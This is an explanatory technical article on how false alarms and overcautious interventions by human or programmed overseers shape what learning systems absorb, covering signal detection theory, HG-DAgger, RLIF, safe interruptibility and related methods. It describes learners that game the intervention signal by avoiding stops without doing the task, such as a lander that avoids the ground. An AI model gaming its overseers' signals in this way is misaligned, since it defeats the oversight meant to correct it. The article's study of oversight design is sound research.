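# What AI learners absorb from overseers' mistaken or overcautious interventions

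## Interventions, false alarms and excess caution

Many AI systems learn while a person or a program watches them. The watcher can stop an action, replace it, penalise it or reject a finished answer, and training then makes the system less likely to repeat whatever prompted the intervention. Some interventions target behaviour that was fine. A penalty for a harmless act enters the training data in the same form as a penalty for a dangerous one, so the system can learn from both. Researchers in robotics, machine reasoning and the safety training of language models have run into this problem, mostly under different names.

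In one example, a company puts a safety driver behind the wheel of a self-driving car that is still learning. The car is the *learner*, and its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action (steer, brake, hold speed) in each situation. The driver is the *overseer*, and taking the wheel is an *intervention*. Training tries to maximize a number called the *reward*, and the company may count an intervention as a negative reward. In a second example, a company pays a rater to score a language model's answers. A user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model answers correctly. The rater is uneasy because the question involves poisonous gas, and gives the answer a low score. In this example, the policy is the model's rule for choosing an answer to a prompt, and the low score is the intervention.

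Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, adapted the safety driver's job to systems learning to play Atari games. At every step, a human sees the game state and the learner's proposed action. If the action is catastrophic, the human sends a safe action to the game instead and replaces the learner's reward with a penalty. Blocking changes what happens in the game, while the penalty changes what the learner is rewarded for. A safety driver can do both, but a rater can only change the reward, because the answer already exists when she reads it. In these experiments, a classifier trained on the human's decisions took over after about four and a half hours, so an overseer can also be a program.

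Interventions take other forms too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and learning methods for robots, describes algorithms that ask an expert to label what the robot should have done, robots that request help in novel or risky states, and people who take control unasked. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write about people who oversee AI systems already in use. They count flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining the system as interventions, along with halting and correcting. They also warn that human oversight can introduce its own inaccuracies and biases.

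### The four outcomes

Behaviour is either acceptable or not, and the overseer either intervenes or stays silent, which gives four combinations. Researchers who study detection use the same scheme for any judgement on ambiguous evidence. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a scowl, which may mean anger or only concentration.

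| Outcome | Behaviour | Overseer | Name in robotics papers | Name in papers on answer checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified intervention | Unacceptable | Intervenes | True positive | True negative |
| False alarm | Acceptable | Intervenes | False positive | False negative |
| Miss | Unacceptable | Stays silent | False negative | False positive |
| Correct silence | Acceptable | Stays silent | True negative | True positive |

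The last two columns are easy to misread when moving between fields. Roboticists treat the alarm as the "positive" event, while researchers who build verifiers (automated checkers that accept or reject a learner's answers) treat acceptance as positive, so all the labels are reversed. When Saunders and colleagues want a very low false-negative rate, they mean that almost no catastrophe should get through. In a paper on a checker of mathematics answers, the same phrase would mean that the checker should reject almost no correct answers.

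All four outcomes depend on where the line between acceptable and unacceptable is drawn. Saunders and colleagues left that to the overseer, but asked that the line separate tolerable behaviour, such as a car driving slowly while it learns, from intolerable behaviour, such as hitting pedestrians. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, used simulated overseers, so they could set the line as a number. Their overseer triggers an emergency stop when the learner's action is worse than the best available action by more than a set amount, B. A clumsy but workable manoeuvre passes when B is large but triggers a stop when B is near zero. The line is harder to draw for fairness because people disagree about what fairness requires. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that anyone who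 measures how well overseers detect unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness.

Whether a takeover looks like a false alarm can depend on how much of the robot's preceding behaviour is considered. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, producing 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. A separately trained model estimated how good each of the robot's actions was. Relative to the best action, the robot's current action scored almost the same when people took over as when they left it alone. However, people took over after periods in which the robot had stopped making progress or was losing it. An analyst who judged each takeover only by the action it interrupted would probably count many of them as false alarms, even though the person was responding to the robot's lack of progress.

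### Rare harms and the false share of interventions

For the arithmetic that follows, call an action acceptable if it would have done no harm. (With real drivers this is hard to establish, because once the driver has the wheel nobody sees what the car would have done.)

Suppose a learner takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are harmful. The overseer catches 95% of the harmful ones and has a *false-alarm rate* of 5%, meaning that she intervenes on 5% of acceptable actions. She therefore stops 95 of the 100 harmful actions and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. The *false share of interventions*, the fraction that were needless, is 495/590, or 84%.

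Nothing has gone wrong in the calculation. Acceptable actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a small fraction of the first group swamps nearly all of the second. In general, if b is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), h the share of harmful actions that the overseer catches and f the false-alarm rate,

```
false share = f(1 − b) / [ f(1 − b) + h·b ]
```

As a learner improves, it attempts fewer catastrophes, so a larger share of the overseer's interventions are false alarms. In the Pong experiment of Saunders and colleagues, the human at first saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations. Once the learner had mostly learned to avoid them, the figure was about one in 100,000. For an overseer who catches 95% of attempted catastrophes and wrongly intervenes in 5% of safe cases, the share of interventions that are false alarms would rise from 90% to 99.98%,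 leaving one justified intervention in roughly 5,300. Real overseers would not hold their rates so steady (a bored driver may react less, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot), but the share would very likely still rise. A high share of false alarms can therefore reflect either a poor overseer or a good learner.

### When a needless intervention is the right decision

An 84% false share sounds like a case for telling the overseer to relax. Whether it is one depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and let justified interventions and correct silences cost nothing. The overseer looks at an action and puts the probability of harm at p. If she intervenes, she wastes C_false with probability 1 − p. If she stays silent, she pays C_miss with probability p. Weighting each cost by its probability, as in the expected-value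 rule that Lynn and colleagues set out, she should intervene when

```
(1 − p) · C_false  <  p · C_miss
```

which rearranges to

```
p  >  C_false / (C_false + C_miss)
```

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a rational driver intervenes whenever the car's chance of hitting something is above 1%. Suppose that chance is 2% at each of a thousand moments. She intervenes every time, and 980 of her interventions turn out to be needless, though none was a mistake given what she knew. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, hers add up to 980 units, while never intervening would have led to 20 misses and 1,980 units.

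The rule works well only if the costs put into it are sensible. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper on decisions in which different errors carry different penalties, deals partly with how to avoid cost tables that make no economic sense. If the driver's table assigned a lower cost to stopping a safe car than to leaving it alone, she would stop the car every time by following the rule. Costs also vary from one moment to the next. Pronovost and colleagues remark that a person can be quick to intervene in safety-critical states and relaxed elsewhere. The formula leads to the same behaviour if a miss near a school crossing costs more than a miss in an empty car park.

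*Excess caution* means intervening at a lower level of risk than the stated losses justify. A high share of false alarms among interventions doesn't prove it. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, suppose again that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Without an overseer, the 100 harmful actions produce 9,900 units of loss. With the overseer, 5 misses produce 495 units and 495 false alarms produce another 495, for a total of 990. She has removed nine tenths of the loss, even though about five in six of her interventions were needless.

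When the same overseer watches the improved Pong player, only about ten in a million actions are catastrophic, and without her they would do 990 units of harm. Her 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50,000 needless interventions. Under these assumptions, she does more harm than good once fewer than about one action in 1,900 is harmful. An overseer who never updates her habits can thus become too cautious simply because the learner got better. She should revise how she interprets her own alarm, which used to indicate a 16% chance of harm, well above the 1% threshold, and now indicates about 0.02%.

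### Ability and willingness

An overseer may have a high false-alarm rate because she cannot tell a dangerous lane change from a safe one, or because she can tell them apart about as well as anyone but steps in on slight evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements on noisy evidence, measures the ability to tell the cases apart separately from the readiness to step in.

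The theory treats the overseer's impression of danger as a quantity that varies continuously. Unacceptable behaviour tends to produce strong impressions and acceptable behaviour weak ones, but both vary from case to case, and the two bell curves overlap. The overseer sets a criterion and intervenes whenever the impression exceeds it. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is her *discriminability*, written d′. The position of the criterion is her *response bias*, written c, which is zero when the criterion sits midway between the curves and negative when she intervenes more readily than that. Anyone who knows the share of harmful actions she catches (the hit rate) and her false-alarm rate can work out d′:

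```
d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
```

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example from memory research. Two people study faces and later have to pick them out from among new ones. Participant A recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. Participant B recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes 50% of the new ones for old. A has the higher percentage correct, 84 to 74, but d′ is 2.0 for both, so their memories are equally good. B just says yes more readily, with a criterion one standard deviation lower.

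Suppose A and B each oversee the 10,000 actions. A stops 84 of the 100 harmful actions and 1,584 acceptable ones, while B stops 98 and 4,950. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors total 3,168 units and B's total 5,148, so B is overcautious. That conclusion depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At B's criterion, the point where B starts to intervene, an acceptable action is about 7.4 times as likely as a harmful one to produce the evidence. Acceptable actions are also 99 times as common, so the odds against harm at that point are about 730 to 1. If a miss were 730 times as bad as a false alarm, B's criterion would be exactly right and A would intervene too rarely.

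The 95%/5% overseer has a d′ of about 3.3 and, like A, a criterion at the midpoint. When harmful cases are 99 times rarer than harmless ones and missing one is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two ratios cancel and the midpoint is the best criterion. So although 84% of her interventions are false alarms, none of that share is due to excess caution. Moving the criterion in either direction would increase the total loss from her errors, and only better discrimination could reduce it.

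Langer and colleagues propose applying the theory to people who oversee AI, and examine how features of the task, the system and the person may affect sensitivity (their word for discriminability) and response bias. Separating the two is useful because they have different remedies. A clearer view of the road, or more time per answer, can raise d′. Wixted notes that instructions and incentives can shift the criterion. A driver whose employer punishes every scratch but never asks about needless takeovers will presumably lower hers.

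The simple formula for d′ assumes bell curves of equal width, and real data often depart from that. Wixted also stresses that a test has to include items of both kinds. An auditor who reviews only the driver's takeovers can estimate what share of them were false, but can't calculate the false-alarm rate or d′ without also reviewing the actions the driver let pass.

### Four sources of needless intervention

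A training log records an action, a stop and perhaps a penalty, whatever the reason for the stop. A needless stop can have at least four causes. They call for different remedies, and they differ in whether the errors occur at random or mostly affect a recognisable kind of behaviour, which influences what a learner can pick up from them.

A *slip* is a failure of execution. The overseer knows the standard and would judge the case correctly on a second look, but presses the wrong button or presses it late. Saunders and colleagues found such errors in the labels for the 20,000 frames of the game Road Runner on which they had trained their automatic blocker. Two of them had done the overseeing themselves, so the overseers probably knew the standard. Twenty minutes of correcting labels, followed by retraining, cut the learner's death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Slips can cause both false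 alarms and misses, and the researchers do not report how many of each they found, though the fall in deaths suggests that misses mattered a good deal.

An overseer with a *wrong belief* sincerely takes acceptable behaviour for unacceptable, and still does after a second look. The robot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues is a likely example. When they compared people's corrections with what the fully trained robot would have done in the same states, the robot's choice was generally at least as good. Both approaches succeeded on about 70 to 80% of attempts, and the researchers attributed the difference between them to different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A supervisor who expects a grasp from the right may see one from the left as an error and correct it. This reading is an inference, because the study recorded what people did and not what they believed,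 and some of them may have just preferred their own way.

An overseer can show *excess caution* even when her beliefs are accurate. The rater in the opening example may correctly estimate a one in a thousand chance that the answer about cleaning products is harmful. If her employer's guidance on how bad each kind of mistake is implies a threshold of one in a hundred for marking answers down, marking this one down is excess caution. More facts about chemistry would not change her score, but a clear statement of the harm a needless low score does might.

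A *deliberately strict standard* is a policy choice, and the overseer who applies it makes no error. The blocker in the Atari experiments gave each action a score and blocked every action that scored above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues set that threshold very low at first, "causing many false positives", and then raised it gradually until the learner could master the game. They accepted the needless blocks in advance so that they would miss almost no catastrophes. Similarly, a company that cannot check thousands of individual judgements may tell raters to mark down every answer that names a toxic mixture. The company may have set the rule stricter than its own interests justify. In that case the excess caution comes from the people who wrote the rule, and retraining the raters will not remove it.

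## How an intervention changes what is learned

When a safety driver takes the wheel, the training log records what she did, that she stepped in, and how the trip turned out. Learning algorithms differ in which of these they use. Some copy her driving, and some treat the takeover itself as a penalty. Others credit each action with what followed it and give the takeover no weight of its own. The same false alarm can therefore reverse a learner's choice under one algorithm and have no effect under another.

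For example, a delivery robot might leave a depot and soon reach a junction between a fast route and a slow route. Both are safe, but the fast route is worth 10 to the company and the slow route 7. The overseer distrusts the fast route and intervenes needlessly on 20% of the trips that take it. She never intervenes on the slow route. A well-trained robot should take the fast route every time.

### Copying the correction

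In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, a person drives and a program learns to predict her actions from sensor data. The program sees only the situations that a competent driver gets into, so after its first mistake it is in an unfamiliar situation and more likely to make another. According to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, if a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations, its extra cost over a run of T steps can reach T²ε, so doubling the length of the run can quadruple the extra cost.

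Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), starts from the expert's demonstrations and then lets the learner drive. The expert labels every situation the learner reaches with the action she would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats. With enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

```
J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·ε + constant
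```

Here J is the total cost of a run, ε is the error rate of the best available policy in the situations that the learners reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is constant, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But the right-hand side includes the expert's own cost, so the guarantee does not correct for her mistakes. If she always labels the junction "slow", a robot that always goes slow satisfies the guarantee even though it loses 3 on every trip.

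A person who labels actions without controlling the car gets no feedback from it, so her labels may be worse. Human-gated DAgger, or *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), therefore lets the human decide when to take over. When she judges that the car has entered an unsafe region, she drives it back to safety and returns control. Only the steps she drives enter the training data. The test task was to weave a car between parked cars on a two-lane road. Every method started with 10,000 demonstrated steps and added about 2,000 in each of five more rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, perhaps because a driver who keeps losing control of the car gives worse labels.

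Because HG-DAgger stores only the corrected steps, needless corrections can teach a robot to avoid a route that was fine. Suppose the robot heads for the fast route on 100 trips, and on 20 of them the overseer takes over at the junction and drives down the slow route. HG-DAgger stores 20 examples of the junction, all labelled "slow", and nothing from the other 80 trips. If the robot started with 50 demonstrations of the fast route and picks the most common label, it switches to the slow route after about 250 trips, when the slow labels outnumber the fast ones. It then keeps taking the slow route, because the overseer never intervenes there and no new labels arrive to correct the error.

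If the data also include the uninterrupted trips, labelled with the robot's own choice, the 100 trips yield 80 examples of "fast" and 20 of "slow". A learner that picks the most common label stays with the fast route, while one that reproduces the proportions in its data goes slow on one trip in five. A learner that outputs a steering angle and minimises squared error steers towards the average, which lies between the two roads and is worse than either. DAgger produces the same split if the overseer labels every visit to the junction and answers "slow" as often as she would have intervened. Unlike using DAgger's labels, storing the robot's own uninterrupted steps turns every mistake the overseer fails to stop into an example to copy.

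False alarms could also make an HG-DAgger car hand over control too readily after training. Kelly and colleagues train several networks and use their disagreement as a measure of doubt. They record the doubt at each takeover and average the last quarter of these records, because by then the policy resembles the final one. They suggest using this average as a threshold above which the trained car would pass control to a more conservative system. But late takeovers are also more likely to be false alarms. If these happen on routine stretches where the networks agree, they lower the threshold, and the car gives up control when nothing is wrong.

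### Avoiding a penalty

Now let the overseer only pause the robot. It then completes its trip and keeps the full reward for it, but training subtracts a penalty P for the pause. On average the fast route earns 10 − 0.2P. With a penalty of 10 that is 8, still better than the slow route's 7. With a penalty of 20 it is 6, and the robot learns to go slow. The break-even penalty is 15. In general, needless pauses reverse the choice when

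```
(false-alarm rate on the better action − rate on the worse one) × P
      >  advantage of the better action
```

If the overseer also paused 20% of slow trips, both routes would lose the same amount and the fast one would stay 3 ahead at any penalty. When the overseer pauses only fast trips, a large penalty means that even a few false alarms can make the robot avoid the fast route. If a company sets P at 1,000 to match the harm of a real collision, its robot will avoid the fast route once the overseer pauses more than three fast trips in a thousand.

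Some designers have no task reward to balance against the penalty. For instance, it is hard to write a program that scores how well a robot has unfolded a cloth. In *RLIF* (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) derive the reward from interventions alone. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. The overseer may then take control for a few steps, which also go into the data. The researchers argue that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. They give the example of a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A learner that copies her learns to brake hard, while one that avoids interventions learns to stay out of such situations.

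At the junction, the fast route is now worth −0.2 and the slow route 0. The training signal doesn't include the 3 points that separate the routes, so given enough data, any false-alarm rate above zero on the fast route makes the robot choose the slow one. A robot that never leaves the depot also scores 0. Pronovost and colleagues, who use RLIF as a baseline when they inject false alarms, prove that RLIF has no task-related basis for choosing among policies that avoid every intervention. In their simulated moon landing, the overseer stopped only descents that were too fast near the ground, and RLIF learned to avoid the ground altogether.

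RLIF can work despite this if overseers are more likely to intervene when the learner does something bad, which Luo and colleagues assume. Their simulated overseer uses a value function, which estimates how much future reward each action leads to. If it rates her intended action above the robot's by more than a margin δ, she intervenes with probability β, and otherwise with probability 1 − β. They set β to about 0.95, so she intervenes needlessly on about 5% of the steps she considers acceptable. The average reward is then −0.95 for a bad step and −0.05 for an acceptable one. Because all acceptable steps lose the same 0.05, the false alarms don't change how steps rank. This holds for any β above one half, but only when false alarms are spread evenly across acceptable behaviour, unlike those at the junction.

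An overseer may judge better than she drives, and Luo and colleagues treat the two abilities separately. Write V* for the value of the best possible policy, V_judge for the value of the policy she judges by, and V_drive for the value of the policy she drives by. Under their assumptions,

```
shortfall of RLIF    ≤  min( V* − V_judge , V* − V_drive ) + δε/(1 − γ)
shortfall of DAgger  ≤  V* − V_drive + δε/(1 − γ)
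```

where ε measures how often the learner departs from her policies and γ is the weight on future reward. A poor driver with good judgement does RLIF little harm. An overseer who both judges by the slow route and drives it has a gap of 3 in each term, so the bound permits exactly the loss in the example.

The experiments vary both abilities. The table below gives results for a robot hand that turns a pen (per cent success) and for two simulated walking machines (scored relative to a reference expert at 100). "Informed" overseers intervene by the value rule, while "random" overseers ignore what the learner is doing.

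| Task | Overseer's own driving score | RLIF, informed | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With informed overseers, RLIF nearly matched or exceeded the reference expert on both walking tasks, even when the overseer could barely make the machine walk. These overseers intervened needlessly on about 5% of acceptable steps, which evidently did little harm. RLIF did much worse with random interventions on the pen task, and on the walker when the overseer was poor at controlling it. Some results varied widely between runs.

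Surprisingly, the learner improved even with random interventions, whose timing contains no information about the task. This is probably because the training data began with expert demonstrations in which every step had a reward of 0, while some of the learner's own steps had −1. The learner could therefore lower its estimated penalties by imitating the demonstrations. The steps the overseer controlled after each takeover probably helped in the same way, which would explain why the walker scored lower when the overseer was less skilled.

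When a learner copies its overseer, a needless takeover by a skilled overseer simply adds another demonstration. HG-DAgger scored 113 when the strongest overseer took over at random and controlled 85% of the walker's steps, compared with 54 when she took over only after her action differed enough from the learner's. With random takeovers by the weakest overseer, it scored only 20. Copying is vulnerable to mistakes in what the overseer does after taking over, while RLIF is vulnerable mostly to mistakes in when she takes over.

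Luo and colleagues also tested overseers with worse judgement. An overseer who scored about 20 when controlling the walker herself trained a robot to score 103 when her value function came from a very good policy, but only 34 when it came from a very poor one. An overseer who scored about 110 herself but judged by the poor value function trained the robot to score 79 on average, though the results varied widely between runs. These bad judgements tend to recur on the same kinds of action, and they did far more harm than random errors spread evenly at a rate of 5%.

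In tests on a real robot arm, a person supervised with a hand controller. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes of work, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. The operator's judgement was evidently good enough for these tasks, but the researchers do not report how many interventions were needless.

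### Replacing an action without a penalty

The overseer could also switch the robot to the slow route without changing the rewards. Whether this changes the policy depends on which action the algorithm credits with the result.

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards and a discount on future rewards. It assumes that the action a policy picks is the action that happens. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) drops that assumption. Its *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the learner's policy is π. At the junction, a policy that always picks "fast" results in "fast" with probability 0.8 and "slow" with probability 0.2.

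Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves one entry towards what it has just observed:

```
Q(s, a)  ←  Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]
```

Here r is the reward, s′ the next state, α the step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. In Langlois and Everitt's version, a is the action that happened. When the overseer replaces "fast" with "slow", the resulting 7 goes into the entry for "slow", so the entry for "fast" receives only the 10s from trips she leaves alone. The estimates settle at 10 for "fast" and 7 for "slow", and her 20% affects neither. The estimates for earlier decisions are also unaffected, because the maximum takes the value of the best next action whether or not the overseer would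 allow it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning's estimates converge to the values they would have without the overseer, provided that every action in every state keeps occurring.

Some other methods ignore the structure of the task, try out whole policies and keep those that earn more. Evolution strategies, for example, make random changes to a policy and keep the successful ones. These methods maximise reward directly, so they take the overseer's replacements into account. Picking "fast" now earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, still more than the 7 from the slow route. If the overseer instead sends the robot back to the depot, and the missed delivery makes the trip worth −10, picking "fast" earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. These methods then switch to the slow route, while Q-learning still picks the fast one.

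Sarsa is an algorithm like Q-learning, but it updates with the value of a particular next action rather than the best one. If an overseer can replace actions, that next action could be the one the policy picks or the one that actually happens. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the policy's pick, and in the limit it ignores replacements just as Q-learning does. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that actually happens, so an action loses value if replacements tend to follow it, but the replacement of the action itself still does not count.

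The difference appears when the overseer can intervene at one of two moments. She either overrides the robot's choice at the junction, or lets it turn onto the fast road and orders it back a moment later. In both cases she intervenes on 20% of fast trips, and a failed trip is worth −10.

| Algorithm | Override at the junction | Order back from the fast road |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Fast (10 against 7) | Fast (10 against 7) |
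| Virtual Sarsa | Fast (10 against 7) | Fast (10 against 7) |
| Empirical Sarsa | Fast (10 against 7) | Slow (6 against 7) |
| Direct reward maximisation | Slow (6 against 7) | Slow (6 against 7) |

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had proved an earlier version of the Q-learning result, for interruptions that temporarily replace the learner's policy with a fixed one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes their goal of *safe interruptibility*, in which a learner's policy converges to whatever would be best if it expected no further interruptions. They showed that Q-learning already has this property and that a modified Sarsa can have it. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to replacements that depend on the learner's policy in any way.

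Under safe interruptibility, a needless stop has no lasting effect on what the learner learns. The proofs of this for Q-learning apply to a table of values after unlimited experience, so they don't cover a robot that uses a neural network and trains for an hour. They also require that every action keeps occurring. If the overseer blocked the fast route every time, the robot would never experience it, and the entry for "fast" would stay at its starting guess. Occasional random exploration would not help, because she would block those attempts too.

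The result also depends on which action the engineers log. If they log the action the robot *proposed*, the entry for "fast" includes the failed trips along with the good ones and settles at 6, below the 7 for "slow". Langlois and Everitt note that in simple cases the designer can choose whether to treat a replacement as a change of action or as part of how the world responds. A one-line change to the logging code may therefore determine whether false alarms affect the policy.

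A drawback of ignoring replacements is that the algorithm ignores justified ones too. If an overseer blocks a dangerous action without a penalty, Q-learning does not count the block against that action. This is one reason to attach a penalty, as in the Atari experiments. Langlois and Everitt found a related weakness in a small grid world, where a bottle of whisky on the learner's path gives a small reward but makes many of the learner's later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to avoid it.

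### Models of when people step in

HG-DAgger and RLIF use takeovers without trying to work out why a particular one occurred. In 2025, Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, built a model of the decision itself. A person who supervises a robot usually has to act before she sees its next move. She therefore compares the value of what she would do with the value of what she expects the robot to do, and steps in if the difference outweighs the effort:

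```
P(intervene | a_human) = Φ( Q(s, a_human) − E[ Q(s, a_expected) ] − c )
```

Here c is the effort of intervening, E averages over the moves she thinks the robot might make, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. Training fits two networks jointly, one for the robot's policy and one for her expectations of the robot. Unlike HG-DAgger, this method also learns from the times she doesn't intervene, which suggest that she expected nothing worth the effort of taking over.

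MILE treats the person as a noisy expert, who picks an action more often the better it is. This allows for mistakes but makes serious ones very rare. If the overseer expects the robot to go fast, and the values 10 and 7 are used directly in the formulas, the probability that she takes over to go slow is below one in ten thousand, even if intervening takes no effort. In the example, she does so on 20% of fast trips. The model has no term for a mistaken view of the routes, so training can only fit these takeovers by raising the estimated value of the slow route or by changing the model of her expectations, so that she expected the robot to do something worse than it was about to do. The trips on which she doesn't intervene make the policy more likely to choose "fast" again.

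If her expectations were wrong, the second explanation would be correct and could in principle keep her false alarms out of the policy. However, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people have an accurate picture of the robot, and they leave the effect of an inaccurate one to future work.

MILE matched or beat every comparison method on four tasks after 15 episodes of simulated supervision. The simulated overseers followed MILE's own formula, which probably helped. On a real robot arm pushing a block through a closely fitting hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. In a study with ten people, it predicted takeovers better than both a plain neural network and a rule that always predicts no takeover.

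MILE's formula uses only the current state, which does not show the stalled progress that preceded takeovers in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. On data held back from fitting, a model based on recent progress detected 61% of the takeover steps, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. Both were imprecise, with only 17.5% of the progress model's alarms and 11% of the other model's coinciding with a real takeover. RLIF has a related problem because it assigns its −1 to the last step of a stall that may have begun much earlier.

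The corrections in that study were also often poor. A fully trained value function rated the person's action above the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. In 30% of the stretches that people drove, the robot ended up further from its goal than when they took over. The researchers concluded that a robot can use takeovers as hints about where to explore but should not copy them exactly.

Q-OIL keeps the task reward and adds a small bonus to the steps that the person drives, whereas RLIF penalises the step before the takeover. In ordinary value learning, reward spreads back to the steps that led to it, so Q-OIL's bonus would make the robot's floundering before a takeover look valuable. Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. The first uses only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but takes all future value from the first, so the bonus cannot spread backwards.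 When the researchers removed this separation, performance fell as they raised the bonus.

Teegavarapu and colleagues thus allow for mistaken corrections, but they assume that corrections become rare as the robot improves, so that the bonus fades. That assumption fails if an overseer keeps stopping 20% of fast trips. At the junction, only a bonus above 3 could lift the slow route above the fast one, and she would renew that bonus whenever the robot went back to the fast route. Q-OIL also includes a weak copying term, with a weight of about 0.1, that does not fade. If every stored correction at the junction is to the slow route, balancing that term against the 3-point difference makes the robot take the slow route on about 3% of trips, a far smaller error than HG-DAgger's complete reversal.

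Four people then supervised simulated robots trained with six methods. Within the limited training time, Q-OIL reached the highest success rates, HG-DAgger learned something, and RLIF failed to learn. RLIF had succeeded earlier with simulated overseers because their interventions tracked individual bad actions, which real people's interventions may not do. On a two-armed robot, Q-OIL slid a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials. The strongest competing method, which also combined copying with task rewards, never completed the task.

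*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) gives most of the overseer's job to a program that learns during training. At intervals, the program either leaves the robot's policy in control or calls one of two helpers. One steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and the other follows a scripted plan. The program receives the task reward minus a penalty for each call and for time spent. At the junction, leaving the robot alone would bring a reward of 10 and diverting it would bring 7 minus the penalty, so a program that began with needless diversions would learn to stop making them. This assumes that the task reward reflects the mistake.

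If the scheduling program always called a reliable helper, it could not detect when the robot no longer needed one. Lin and colleagues therefore schedule periodic *probes*, during which the robot works unassisted. After several successful probes in a row, the unassisted periods get longer. On a ring-moving task, the robot's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%. The average success rate over five real tasks was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for the best rival methods. People controlled 0.77% of training steps, but people and helpers together intervened in 56%. Every version with the scheduling program also included the probes, so the probes' separate effect is unknown.

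People can still take over as a safety override, but their takeovers get no comparable check, and the steps they control are stored with the demonstrations. The probes are also biased toward the demonstrated path. A robot passes by making enough progress along that path without straying too far from it, or by finishing the task. If the demonstrator took the slow route, a robot that took the fast one would fail unless it finished before the probe ended, and the program would give it less time alone after failing.

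## False stops in games and simulated control tasks

A learner that flies or walks has many more ways to avoid its overseer than a delivery robot at a junction does, and it can use some of them without doing the task. Pronovost and colleagues studied this problem with emergency stops, the most basic form of intervention, in which the overseer ends the attempt without showing the learner what it should have done.

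The researchers used a policy that already played well in place of human overseers, and they could add mistakes at known rates. Many of the tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the learner fires engines to land a craft gently. A flight succeeded if it scored at least 200 points, and the researchers measured success with the overseer switched off.

### Avoiding stops without landing

For any policy, one could in principle list how often it takes each action in each situation. Write d(s, a) for these frequencies, with later steps counting for less, and φ(s, a) for the chance that the overseer stops action a in situation s. Then

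```
stop rate = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)
```

Pronovost and colleagues treat each list d as a point in space. The achievable lists form a solid with flat sides, and because the stop rate is linear in d, the policies with the lowest stop rate fill one face of it. That face is a single point if the overseer stops every departure from the best policy, but it is huge if she stops only one blunder in one situation. The researchers measure how informative she is by the largest gap in true reward between two policies on the face. A small gap means that avoiding her stops is nearly enough to do the task well.

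The overseer who stopped only fast descents near the ground left a large gap, because her face contains gentle landings as well as the ground-avoiding flights that RLIF learned. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running machine, RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward only slowly. The researchers also prove that no fixed rule for picking a policy from the face works for every task. If the face contains two policies that behave differently, some reward makes the chosen one wrong, so picking the right one requires information from another source.

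Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), takes it from a *prior policy* that already knows something about the task. In most of the experiments, the prior came from copying the expert's demonstrations, with varying success. At each step the learner receives

```
− stop  −  ω · KL( learner ‖ prior )
```

where "stop" is 1 if the overseer intervened and 0 otherwise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learner's probabilities for its next action are from the prior's, and ω sets how much that matters.

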